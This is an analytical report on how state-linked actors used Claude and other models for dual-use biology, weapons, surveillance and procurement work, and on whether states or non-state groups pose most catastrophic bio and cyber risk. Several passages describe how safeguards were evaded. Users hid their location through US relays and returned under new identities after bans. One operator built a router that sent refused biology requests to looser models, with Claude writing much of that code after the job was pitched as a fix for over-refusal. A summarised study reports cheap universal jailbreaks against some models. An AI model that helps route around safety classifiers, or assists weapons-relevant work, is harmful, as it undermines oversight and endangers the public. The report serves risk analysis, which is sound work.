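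| Making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more harmful | Military research institute, working with civilian researchers | Not named | None with the grant application; later, editing of research documents | Blocked every request about the application |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | "Credible", type not given | Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 | Data analysis, study design and editing | Kept the researcher on the weakest models |
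| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, disable immune defenses | State-associated infectious disease laboratory | Opus 5 | A complete grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
| Animal venoms as a source of new drugs | State-supported research program | Not named | A catalogue of toxins and a system for optimizing them | Largely let the work proceed |
| Redesigning toxins | National public research program | Not named | Design work and quarterly progress reports | Largely let the work proceed |

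The bird flu case has the weakest visible link to a state. NBC News, as quoted by Common Dreams, reported that in each case Anthropic suspected the user had ties to a government or military in a banned country, had tried to hide their location and identity, or both.

### Regional blocks and bans

Anthropic does not offer Claude in some countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, as Gounder (2026) notes in *Anthropic report*. The users in all five cases got around this restriction, for instance by routing their traffic through computers in the United States. The restriction may still have stopped other people, since they would not appear among the cases.

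The chikungunya researchers normally reached AI models through a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. The platform used a service that did not retain customers' messages, so investigators had few messages to read. In May 2026 Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform. It also worked with partners to take down the relay networks and shared its findings with other AI companies and governments.

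The operator regained access within days of the ban. Within weeks it was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities, and its customers were still reaching Claude through partners that kept no data. This is the only biological case in which Anthropic reports what happened after a ban, so it is unclear whether a quick return is typical, but Anthropic says that state actors of concern "routinely evade" its access controls.

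Before the ban, the platform's developer had also built a system that passed requests refused by Claude to a competitor's model. After the ban, it changed the service to send biology requests to more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if a request Claude would normally reject still reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developer presented the job as a fix for excessive refusals. Gounder points out that Anthropic has not said which other model received the requests or whether it answered them. If it did, Anthropic's safeguards reduced Claude's part in the research but may not have slowed it.

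Anthropic blocked these researchers' attempts to use Claude for the grant application, but Claude later helped edit documents from the same line of research, although the NBC account says all of their attempts were blocked. Anthropic infers from these documents that the work had gone beyond a funding proposal. The documents described the changes to the virus as a loss of biological function, although the original application had proposed to enhance it.

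In the orthopoxvirus case, the account was a reseller's relay that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Its operator logged in through proxies that it shared with a group of accounts Anthropic had already banned. Banning a relay cuts off all its customers at once, but they can look for another supplier. Arguments in which a ban delays an attacker by weeks, such as the novice argument by Clymer and colleagues, would need a much shorter delay for users like these.

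### What the classifiers stopped

The five cases give some evidence of how classifiers built to keep novices from making known weapons affect other people. The classifiers interfered with state-linked researchers' work when it resembled the dangers they were built to catch, but mostly not otherwise.

The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, using only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 because the classifiers on stronger models block this kind of work. Anthropic estimates that the help was limited, "primarily clerical", and much less than a more capable model would have given. "Clerical" seems to understate the help, which included proposing and designing studies and deciding which experiments to prioritize. But the models could not do expert-level biology, and the research plan was at a very early stage. Anthropic also thinks the group probably had physical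 samples of the virus, so the plan was not purely theoretical.

Confining a researcher to weak models is a benefit that isn't counted in a safety argument about novices. But it lasts only while the weakest available model is too weak to help much. Developers improve their cheaper models too, and other companies offer models with looser safeguards.

The orthopoxvirus application shows how much a stronger model could do once the classifiers let a request through. Opus 5 drafted the central hypothesis, the experimental design, the statistical plan and the fallback plans. The classifiers did not block the request because the project's stated aim was to weaken a virus. Anthropic reports that the applicants proposed to remove a gene and confirm that the virus became less harmful. Gounder describes nearly the reverse, a project to alter orthopoxviruses so that they could better evade immune defenses.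 Anthropic is concerned that knowing which genes defeat the immune system is equally useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen that ability.

The drafting was strikingly fast, but its significance is unclear because Anthropic doesn't report how good the application was, whether anyone funded it, or how long the applicant would have taken alone. Even if a laboratory saved weeks on paperwork, it would still have to do the experiments.

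In the two toxin cases, the classifiers by design mostly did not interfere with the work. The venom researcher was looking for new painkillers and antidepressants, but the catalogue also included molecules that act on the targets of paralytic toxins. The other researcher worked on a bacterial toxin and a protein from a hemorrhagic fever virus, and told Claude to describe both vaguely in progress reports to the national program. The vagueness could be a sign of secret weapons work, but scientists also hide unpublished results from rivals.

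Anthropic's stated reason for banning the users in both toxin cases was that they broke its rules on location, not the biology. A scientist doing the same work for a government in a supported country would not have broken those rules, so Anthropic's regional policy restricts only some states' researchers, whatever they are working on.

Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably tell good intent from bad in highly technical work, and that the only safe way to offer the strongest biological capabilities is through programs for trusted users. These programs would check the customer's identity and institution as well as the request, and would require some data retention, which the chikungunya platform had avoided.

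Anthropic has published the closest thing to a count of state-linked use of commercial models for biology and weapons. It reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Some had notable dual-use potential, but the company did not say how many. The review covered only activity that Anthropic could connect to an institution.

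### Disagreement over what the scientists were doing

Two former US officials reviewed Anthropic's report before its release. Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs at the Pentagon under President Obama, told Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the cases were chilling examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, said the findings gave real-world support to fears that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens.

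Weber's description is stronger than Anthropic's. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that Anthropic didn't know whether the chikungunya research "was meant to be weaponised", though he found it concerning that a military institution was doing it. Anthropic presents the cases as evidence that state actors of concern are associated with significant dual-use research and want to use Claude for it. It explicitly says it is not presenting them as evidence of an imminent biological threat.

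Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody can tell from these cases whether the research had any connection to a weapons program. The diseases involved are current public health problems, he said, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. Military institutes also have ordinary reasons to study infections, as the US military does to protect its troops. Evading the regional blocks might indicate secrecy, or it might mean only that scientists wanted the best tools for their careers. Another biosecurity expert, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, also thought the cases could involve legitimate researchers seeking the same help their American and European colleagues get.

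Weber supports his reading by saying that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons. If he is right, research for one of their militaries is more worrying than the same research elsewhere. But Al Mauroni and Glen Cross find that open sources do not prove that China has an active offensive program, though they think its leaders could turn extensive dual-use research toward weapons, according to a summary of their article by the Center for Global Security Research (2026) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Weber may know of classified evidence that he could not cite. Anthropic has not said that any of the five cases took place in these countries.

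Anthropic adds that a scientist's sincerity doesn't show whether the work serves a weapons program. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons program, believed they were doing basic or defensive research. The warning is fair, but it makes suspicion hard to disprove, because innocent-looking work by an honest scientist could be either legitimate research or part of a weapons program. Telling them apart requires evidence about the institution. Koblentz would look at the researchers' publications, their institution's affiliations, the source of their funding and other signs that the country has an active weapons program.

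Outsiders can't make those checks because Anthropic withheld the names they would need, reasonably arguing that identifying scientists who may have done nothing wrong could expose them to harm. Combs, in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quotes an X user who complained that Anthropic was again making claims "that cannot be verified", and reports accusations that AI companies stir up panic to show how powerful their models are. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in how people saw its safeguards, because it was planning to go public that fall, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026).

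On the other hand, several details, such as the platform's quick return, are embarrassing for Anthropic. Weber and Monarez say the findings are important, but reviewing a report is different from examining the account records behind it. A government body with access to those records could check the findings more thoroughly. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, wants similar scrutiny of the models themselves. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), he says the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for national security risks.

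### Conventional weapons, intelligence and procurement

The purpose is much clearer in Anthropic's conventional weapons cases. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports six such cases, including a missile-building cell in Yemen and a team of Russian freelancers working on drones. The other four involve users in China and Russia who appear to have worked for their countries' militaries, governments or defense industries.

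The case with the clearest link to a military is GTG-17002, in which a Chinese defense researcher used Claude to build about 16 software modules for jamming radar and suppressing air defenses. The researcher's account data and conversations with Claude showed links to Chinese research institutions, including the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Sciences. The software ranked an opponent's radars, missile sites and command posts by value and vulnerability. Partway through the project, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker and major air bases.

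This researcher also ran a separate model on an internal network and connected the software to it. Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to the researcher, but a ban doesn't affect a model running on someone else's machines or erase code Claude has already written. The Next Web describes a similar problem in Mali, where a consultant whom Anthropic linked to state intelligence used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. That system ran on local models, so it kept working after the ban.

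Another Chinese user, GTG-17001, worked on a system for intercepting torpedoes. Claude helped write parts of the control software and a proposal of more than 200 pages, then critiqued each draft as a hostile reviewer so that the user could improve it. Anthropic believes the user was associated with a defense manufacturer that hoped to supply the Chinese navy, but could not identify the company.

GTG-17003 used Claude to collect intelligence on American directed-energy weapons, which damage targets with microwaves or other focused energy. The user, a self-described editor in China who led a team of three, wanted to identify a particular component and its supplier, and prepared briefings for senior party, military or security officials. All the information came from open or commercial sources. Anthropic judged the work "state-grade" because of its breadth and sophistication, although the company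 no longer treats sophistication as a reliable clue in cyber cases.

The Russian user, GTG-27006, was a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau. The user had Claude find intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong who could supply European-made goods, and draft requests for quotes that hid the real customer. Briefings to the manager's director openly described the arrangement as a way around European trade controls. Some orders cited government and defense contracts, but Anthropic could not confirm every customer. Each request to Claude looked like routine office work, so a classifier that judged messages one at a time would have been unlikely to stop them.

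Developers' misuse safety arguments mostly concern biological, chemical and cyber risks, so they would leave out much of this activity even if they covered state actors. Anthropic has since introduced classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. It does not report that any of these four users deployed a weapon with Claude's help.

The cases make it hard for a developer to exclude states by arguing that they have no interest in commercial models or can't get access to them. A developer could still argue that states gain too little to matter, since Anthropic measured neither the results of the research nor what the same people could have done with other tools. For biology, though, Anthropic says it could give that assurance about its 2025 models but not about its current ones. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later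 model, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably could not replace the rare expertise a well-resourced weapons team needs, but finds that this conclusion depends heavily on the judgment of a few experts.

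## Do states or non-state groups pose most of the catastrophic risk, in cyber operations and in biology?

States probably pose most of the baseline risk of catastrophe in both domains. In biology, non-state attackers probably account for most of the risk that AI adds before safeguards, because a model can give them skills they lack, whereas the states that could already attack mostly lack a reason to. In cyber operations, criminals probably cause most of the financial damage that AI adds, but nobody has good evidence about who would use AI to kill large numbers of people. These judgments are tentative because few researchers have estimated the risk from states and non-state groups separately.

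A catastrophe here means a single event that kills at least 1,000 people or does billions of dollars of damage. The death threshold comes from the safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues.

### Why states hack daily but hold back from spreading disease

| | Cyber operation | Contagious biological agent |
|---|---|---|
| What a state gains | Secrets, money, sabotage short of war | Little that other weapons don't offer |
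| Deniability | Often good for months | Good if the outbreak looks natural, but a secret weapon can't deter anyone |
| Likely retaliation | Sanctions, criminal charges, hacking in return | Possibly war, even nuclear war |
| Can the attacker confine the harm? | Usually | No |
| Reuse | Many times, until defenders fix the flaw | Harder once the first outbreak prompts vaccines and immunity |
| What blocks a non-state group | Defenses, and a lack of skill or patience | A lack of practical skill, materials and a safe place to work |

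A government can spy by computer cheaply and with little risk to itself. According to SecurityWeek, a China-linked group had been spying on academic, medical and military research institutions in North America for several years when Google reported on the campaign in June 2026. A group that is exposed loses its access and some of its tools, but its staff can start again elsewhere.

Contagious agents are much less useful to governments. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, describes how participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks reasoned about biological weapons. Many doubted that states would want them, because they are difficult and expensive to develop, are hard to aim, and have no record of working well. One forecaster pointed out that bullets, poisons and nuclear weapons are all easier to direct at a target.

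A government that released a contagious virus couldn't count on keeping it out of its own cities. It could vaccinate its people first, but a mass vaccination campaign would be hard to hide, and the virus might change enough to escape the vaccine. Japan's army lost more than 1,700 soldiers after they entered an area it had contaminated. The government could also face extreme retaliation. Britain has promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states, but it has reserved the right to review that promise if biological weapons threaten it.

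These reasons are weaker for anthrax and toxins, which do not normally spread from person to person. The reasons also discourage using biological weapons more than possessing them. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then built the largest biological weapons program in history and reportedly produced tons of smallpox virus.

An apocalyptic group may lack this restraint. It has no cities to protect and might welcome an epidemic that spread everywhere, as R.I.S.E. presumably would have. But few groups want that, because most terrorists claim to fight for some population, which an epidemic would also kill. Williams reports that many forecasters thought biological weapons had little strategic value for non-state groups either.

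### Who would cause a catastrophic cyberattack?

Espionage is not catastrophic even when it is frequent, so two attacks from 2017 are a better guide to how much damage a state can do with a computer program.

In May 2017 a worm called WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment. Estimates of its cost range from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion. England's National Health Service canceled about 19,000 appointments, and the British government put the cost to the service at £92 million. A security researcher stopped most of the spread by registering a web address that the worm checked before running. The American and British governments blame North Korea.

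NotPetya followed in June. The attackers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian tax program, and it spread from there by itself. It looked like ransomware but scrambled data permanently. It crippled the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and many other firms outside Ukraine, including some in Russia. Tom Bossert, a former White House homeland security adviser, confirmed to Wired that the official damage estimate was more than $10 billion. The American and British governments blame Russian military intelligence.

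Both programs used EternalBlue, an attack tool that a group called the Shadow Brokers had published after someone took it from the US National Security Agency. Both spread far beyond their makers' control. The record therefore supports the worries that states build tools others can steal and that they sometimes fail to confine the harm to their intended target.

Yet $10 billion is only about 2 percent of the $500 billion in yearly cybercrime damage that Anterola and colleagues use as their baseline, and attackers below the top two tiers cause 82 percent of that damage. Criminals have also caused billions of dollars in damage with a single attack. In 2024 a ransomware gang broke into Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments across the United States, and the attack cost its owner about $3 billion that year.

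None of these attacks is known to have killed 1,000 people. Criminals have a reason to avoid killing on that scale, since they want victims who can pay and don't want to become a police priority. When the DarkSide gang caused the shutdown of a major American fuel pipeline in 2021, it said it wanted money, not social disruption, and within days it said it was closing.

A state at war might want to disrupt its enemy's infrastructure. In February 2024, American agencies warned that a Chinese state group called Volt Typhoon had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years, and judged that it was preparing for sabotage in a crisis. China denies this. Cutting off power or water to a large region for weeks could kill many people, and states are the only attackers known to have prepared for disruption on this scale.

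The barrier for everyone else is getting lower. In 2017, WannaCry relied on a stolen American tool. The automated system that Google found attacking French websites built its attacks from published software updates, and Google did not link it to a state. Few flaws allow a worm to spread as WannaCry did, but a criminal group would no longer need an intelligence agency's help to exploit such a flaw quickly.

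### State biological programs and their routes to disaster

The United States assesses that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programs. The State Department (2025) reviewed compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention in its April 2025 arms control report, with separate entries on China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) quotes the department's judgment that North Korea has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" program.

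The judgments about Iran and China are more cautious. The State Department thinks Iran has not abandoned its intention to research biological agents for offensive purposes, and could use legitimate research to produce weapons if its leaders chose to. It says China has never fully accounted for the biological weapons program it ran from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, but does not assert that China has an active one. According to The Washington Times (2025), the report also found that China's military was using AI in biological and toxin research with potential military applications.

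Outsiders can't check most of the evidence, and American intelligence agencies have been badly wrong before, as when they judged in 2002 that Iraq had an active biological weapons program. Satellite images published in 2024 do show that Russia has built ten new buildings at Sergiev Posad-6, a military site that worked on smallpox and Ebola weapons during the Cold War. Russian officials call the expansion biodefense, and the images can't show whether that is true.

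Even if none of these governments plans to start an epidemic, a program could still lead to one. A government that expected to fall in a war would have less to fear from retaliation, so it might use a weapon it would hold back in peacetime.

A state can release a pathogen by accident, without deciding to attack. In 1971 smallpox broke out in the Soviet port of Aralsk, probably after a weapons test on a nearby island, and killed three people. The Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia's anti-plague laboratory* (2026) describes conflicting official accounts of the death of an employee at a Russian plague research institute. The case suggests how hard it could be for other countries to learn about a dangerous leak in time, though it is not evidence of weapons work. Participants in the 2022 tournament forecast how many laboratory escapes would each kill more than 1,000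 people by 2050. The median forecast was 0.5 among experts on biological risk and 0.68 among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions.

Someone could also steal an agent from a state laboratory. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefense institute, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial, and a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the deadliest biological attack by a non-state actor in recent decades depended on a government's materials and training.

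Finally, a state could pass materials or knowledge to a proxy or another state. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) concludes that more conflicts outside the great powers would probably raise the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, mostly through the transfer of capabilities and AI-assisted planning. After such a transfer, a safety analyst would have trouble deciding whether to count the harm as state or non-state.

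### The case that non-state groups dominate added risk

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries most about small actors when it comes to biological weapons. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) separates their misuse of AI, mainly for biological and cyber weapons, from misuse by large actors, who might use it to impose totalitarian rule. That second risk is the main reason he considers states a major danger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his argument that most individual attackers are disturbed people whose behavior is hard to predict, and that the unskilled ones "might have stood to benefit the most" from AI that made mass killing easier.

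*Dark Speculation* (2025) attributes a similar argument to Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic. He argues that few people both know how to make a biological weapon and want to use one. AI could give the people who want to use one the skills to make it.

A formula from Anterola and colleagues shows why this matters more for non-state groups than for states:

Risk = N × P × H

N is the number of attacks attempted per year, P is the chance that an attempt gets through every step, and H is the harm from a successful attack. For a non-state group, P has been close to zero, and technical help raises it. For a state, N is the main limit, because the government chooses not to attack. If P rises from 1 to 10 percent for a group that makes one attempt a year, the expected number of successful attacks rises tenfold, but if P rises from 50 to 90 percent for a government that never attacks, that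 number stays at zero.

A novice may also gain more than a specialist from ordinary access to information. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting, a researcher at the nonprofit SecureBio, says that typing in a question and getting a full synthesis is starkly different from searching for the pieces yourself and probably failing. A state institute may benefit less because it already employs people who know where to find the information.

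The weak point is the assumption that a lack of skill holds non-state attackers back. Amodei himself says there is evidence that many terrorists are relatively well educated. If some of them could already learn the work but choose guns and bombs instead, then N is small for them too, and a better tutor would change less than Karnofsky's argument implies.

Past warnings are a reason for caution about both states and non-state groups. CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, describes a long history of hype about terrorists using weapons of mass destruction, but also notes that before September 2001, senior American officials were so preoccupied with states such as Iraq that they discounted al-Qaeda.

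### The case that only states can finish the work

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University, studied the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African bioweapons programs and Aum Shinrikyo for her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She argues that written instructions contain only part of the knowledge a weapons program needs. Teams build up the rest by working together for years, and it fades when they break up. The Soviet Union took years to move production of an anthrax weapon to a new plant at Stepnogorsk, even though the plant had the written procedures and help from experienced staff.

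Secrecy hampered Aum, and it hampers state programs too. Iraq and South Africa had money, trained scientists and state protection, but achieved little compared with the superpowers. If programs like these struggled, a small group hiding from the police would have a much harder time. On this view, catastrophic biological weapons require a large, stable and well-managed organization, which usually means a state.

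A chatbot would then remove a barrier that was never the main one. The best reply is that models are beginning to supply some practical knowledge too. The Virology Capabilities Test measures the ability to troubleshoot failed experiments, which scientists usually learn in the laboratory. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 matched a top team of virologists on it. Still, a correct written answer doesn't show that a beginner could follow it successfully in a laboratory.

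Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence also makes many states look less dangerous, because a program with a large budget and poor management might never produce a usable weapon. Her argument can therefore raise estimates of the state share of biological risk while lowering estimates of the total.

States may not always hold back. Some forecasters in the 2022 tournament thought that technology might eventually make biological weapons cheaper or allow an attacker to target a particular population, and Amodei raises the second possibility too. A targeted weapon would weaken a government's fear of harming its own people. AI could then increase the number of attacks by states, even if their scientists needed no help from it to make existing weapons.

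### What forecasts and risk models estimate

The 2022 tournament is unusual in giving separate forecasts for biological attacks by states and by others. Its 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 14 experts on biological risk. The table gives the median number of attacks that each group expected by 2050.

| Deaths in the attack | Forecasters | State attacks | Non-state attacks | State share |
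|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 | Biological risk experts | 1.4 | 2 | 41% |
| More than 1,000 | Superforecasters | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| More than 100,000 | Biological risk experts | 0 | 0 | – |
| More than 100,000 | Superforecasters | 0.15 | 0.038 | 80% |

Among the superforecasters, the state share rises with the size of the attack, which fits the view that the largest attacks need a state's resources. The experts' zeros are hard to reconcile with their 3 percent estimate of the chance that an engineered pathogen kills at least a tenth of humanity, although only seven of them completed the final survey that produced that estimate. Williams suggests that participants may not have connected their overall estimates with particular routes to disaster. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its forecasts are more useful for estimating baseline risk than the risk AI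 adds.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports forecasts from 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, under various assumptions about AI and safeguards.

The median expert put the baseline risk of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected that to happen after 2030, but o3 did so within months of the survey. If the expert forecast is right, AI adds 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk, or at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

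These figures combine all attackers, but another scenario suggests which attackers the experts had in mind. They predicted a yearly risk of 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They predicted 0.4 percent if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required synthetic DNA sellers to screen customers and orders. These measures would remove about 89 percent of the risk that AI had added (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points).

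A state could make its own DNA and might steal an unprotected model, so the measures would do little to stop it. The experts therefore seem to have attributed most of the added risk to non-state actors, which is unsurprising because the scenario was about non-experts. For the same reason, the scenario can't show how much risk AI adds through states.

Other models of biological risk simply leave states out:

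- GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, combines past cases with expert judgments to estimate the risk from lone attackers. It assumes that AI enables an extra 10 percent of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack then rises from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. State misuse needs a separate analysis.
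- *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) estimates casualties per incident for novice non-state attackers, who must research, procure, build and deploy a weapon.

In their 2026 biology model, Anterola and colleagues developed only P and gave no values for N or H, so readers can't use the model to compare states with other actors.

Cyber models come closer to comparing states with non-state groups, although Anterola and colleagues assume, without deriving it from evidence, that states account for a tiny share of added harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* covers nine scenarios, each with an attacker from one of RAND's five levels. With the AI of October 2025, the largest proportional rise in risk came from phishing by amateurs. Because hobbyists generally can't attack infrastructure targets, the two scenarios about sabotaging them use attackers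 at the fourth level, where RAND places state operations.

The simulated experts thought the AI of 2025 could not yet help much with sophisticated break-ins at large facilities, but that a system able to solve the hardest benchmark tasks probably could. The estimates measure only economic harm, and no scenario has a top-level state sabotaging infrastructure during a war, so the estimates leave out the kind of cyberattack most likely to kill thousands of people.

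Better numbers are scarce partly because relevant data are often classified, particularly on how states use AI, and because research on AI and weapons could itself break national security laws or treaties. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes both obstacles in a passage quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Catastrophic attacks are also too rare to show which forecasters are right, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which draws on a workshop of specialists, describes checking expert estimates against real outcomes as an unsolved problem.

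### Baseline and added risk in each domain

In cyber operations, states pose most of the baseline risk of catastrophe, although criminals do most of the baseline damage in an ordinary year. States are behind the costliest known attack and have prepared to sabotage infrastructure.

The risk that AI adds is distributed differently, because a state that already has access to a power grid needs a better hacking tool less than it needs an order to attack. Criminals and activists gain abilities that once required a large team, so they probably account for most of the added financial harm, including some multibillion-dollar attacks. For attacks that kill thousands, the main source of added risk depends on whether AI does more to help states break into additional infrastructure or to equip the few non-state attackers who want mass deaths. Neither the models nor the observed cases show which effect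 is larger.

In biology, states probably account for most of the baseline risk of the largest attacks, although the forecasts suggest a nearly even split for attacks that kill just over 1,000 people. The superforecasters' figures imply an annual risk of about 0.5 percent for a state attack that kills more than 100,000 people and 0.14 percent for a non-state one.

GovAI's model implies that AI could add 0.85 percentage points of risk through lone attackers. To add as much through states, AI would have to make state attacks more than two and a half times as likely, which is hard to believe while states are held back mainly by a lack of motive. Non-state attackers therefore probably account for most of the added risk before safeguards. But if safeguards removed 89 percent of the added risk from lone attackers, as the experts' forecasts suggest they could, only about 0.09 percentage points would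 remain. AI would then need to raise the risk of a state attack by only about a sixth to add as much through states. These figures come from different people answering different questions, so the exact threshold is unreliable, but a modest effect on states could matter once safeguards against novices work well.

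## How much does a frontier model add for a state program that has other options?

A frontier model probably adds little to a large, established biological weapons program and more to a poor or new one. In cyber operations it can help even a strong intelligence service, at least until free models catch up. These are rough judgments because the published trials with experts are small and none tested a team that resembles a state program.

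The argument for leaving states out is that another commercial model would add little to what they already have. A state program employs specialists who know most of what a model could tell them. It has laboratories, as well as classified results that commercial models presumably never saw in training. If it wants an AI assistant, it can build one, or download one and run it where no developer can monitor its use.

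This substitution argument has three premises: other models are nearly as good, experts learn little from a model, and no model can supply what states lack. Any one of them, if completely true, would be enough to show that a frontier model adds little to a state program. Each is only partly true, so how much the model adds depends on how true the three are in combination.

### How far behind the free models are

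Open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by about four to seven months in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) each compare the two groups, and the research group Epoch AI keeps a running series of comparisons in *Open-weight models*. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, were the strongest open-weight models in several of these tests.

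| Measured by | Skill | Open-weight model | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | Average of the leaders since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

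AISI had measured a cyber gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed by the following summer. In May 2026, Dario Amodei gave an estimate less favorable to the open models, putting China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

A model that lags by months can be much less capable. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared a new Chinese model with the leading American ones on 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The American models achieved arbitrary code execution on an average of 20 of the flaws, while Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps, against 28.5 for the American models, though it finished the whole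 attack in one of its ten attempts. A state that needed a working browser attack that month could not have treated Kimi K3 and the American models as interchangeable.

Less is known about the gap in biology, and AISI warns against extending its cyber results to other fields. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 92.9 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On harder science problems, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5 percent and Mythos Preview 83 percent. Neither test involves weapons work. A speaker in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* also notes that models already score above experts on many biology tests, which makes it hard to tell strong models apart.

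China's government may also have better options than these comparisons suggest, because it could ask a domestic company for a model before its public release. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). North Korea or Iran would more likely have to wait until the weights were public.

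### What a few months are worth

If a developer withheld a model, a state would wait roughly the length of the lag for a free equivalent. For a biological program that takes five years, a six-month lag is a modest delay, during which work would continue. In cyber operations, six months is a long time, and defenders can use it to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tools, which is why AISI calls the gap a preparation time. Later in the year, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. By then, a state without access to American models could do this too.

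The wait for a comparable downloadable model also starts again with every closed release. A state that always has the newest closed model therefore stays several months ahead of one that relies on downloads, even though its advantage from any single model is temporary.

American releases may help create the free models that the substitution argument treats as fixed. Rivals can train a model on another model's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic lists it among the seven kinds of misuse in its September 2026 report, and the only misuse case involving its strongest class of models was illicit distillation. If a release makes an open-weight equivalent appear sooner, the developer can't count that equivalent as something the state would have had anyway.

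### Shopping around for weak safeguards

A state can also choose among commercial models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study for the AI safety research organization FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models. They combined publicly known jailbreaking techniques into 1,000 random and 500 expert-designed attacks, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. They counted an attack as universal if it worked more than 75 percent of the time in at least one of these fields.

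Testers found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but they found many in the other two models, from Google and xAI, by random search at an average cost of less than $300 each. An attacker stopped by one developer's safeguards may therefore get help from another developer's model. Results also varied by field within a single company's model. The tests left out methods that adapt to a model's responses, which a state team would certainly try, so they don't show that any of the four models would withstand a state.

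This finding implies that a well-protected model adds less risk, if the poorly protected ones are about as capable. The argument is awkward for the industry as a whole, though, because every developer could excuse its own model by pointing to another developer's.

Weak safeguards on other models matter most for requests that a frontier model would refuse. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did and never refused to develop a software exploit. Users who run it themselves can also remove any refusals it has. A weapons laboratory may find a slightly older model that always answers more useful than a newer one that sometimes refuses.

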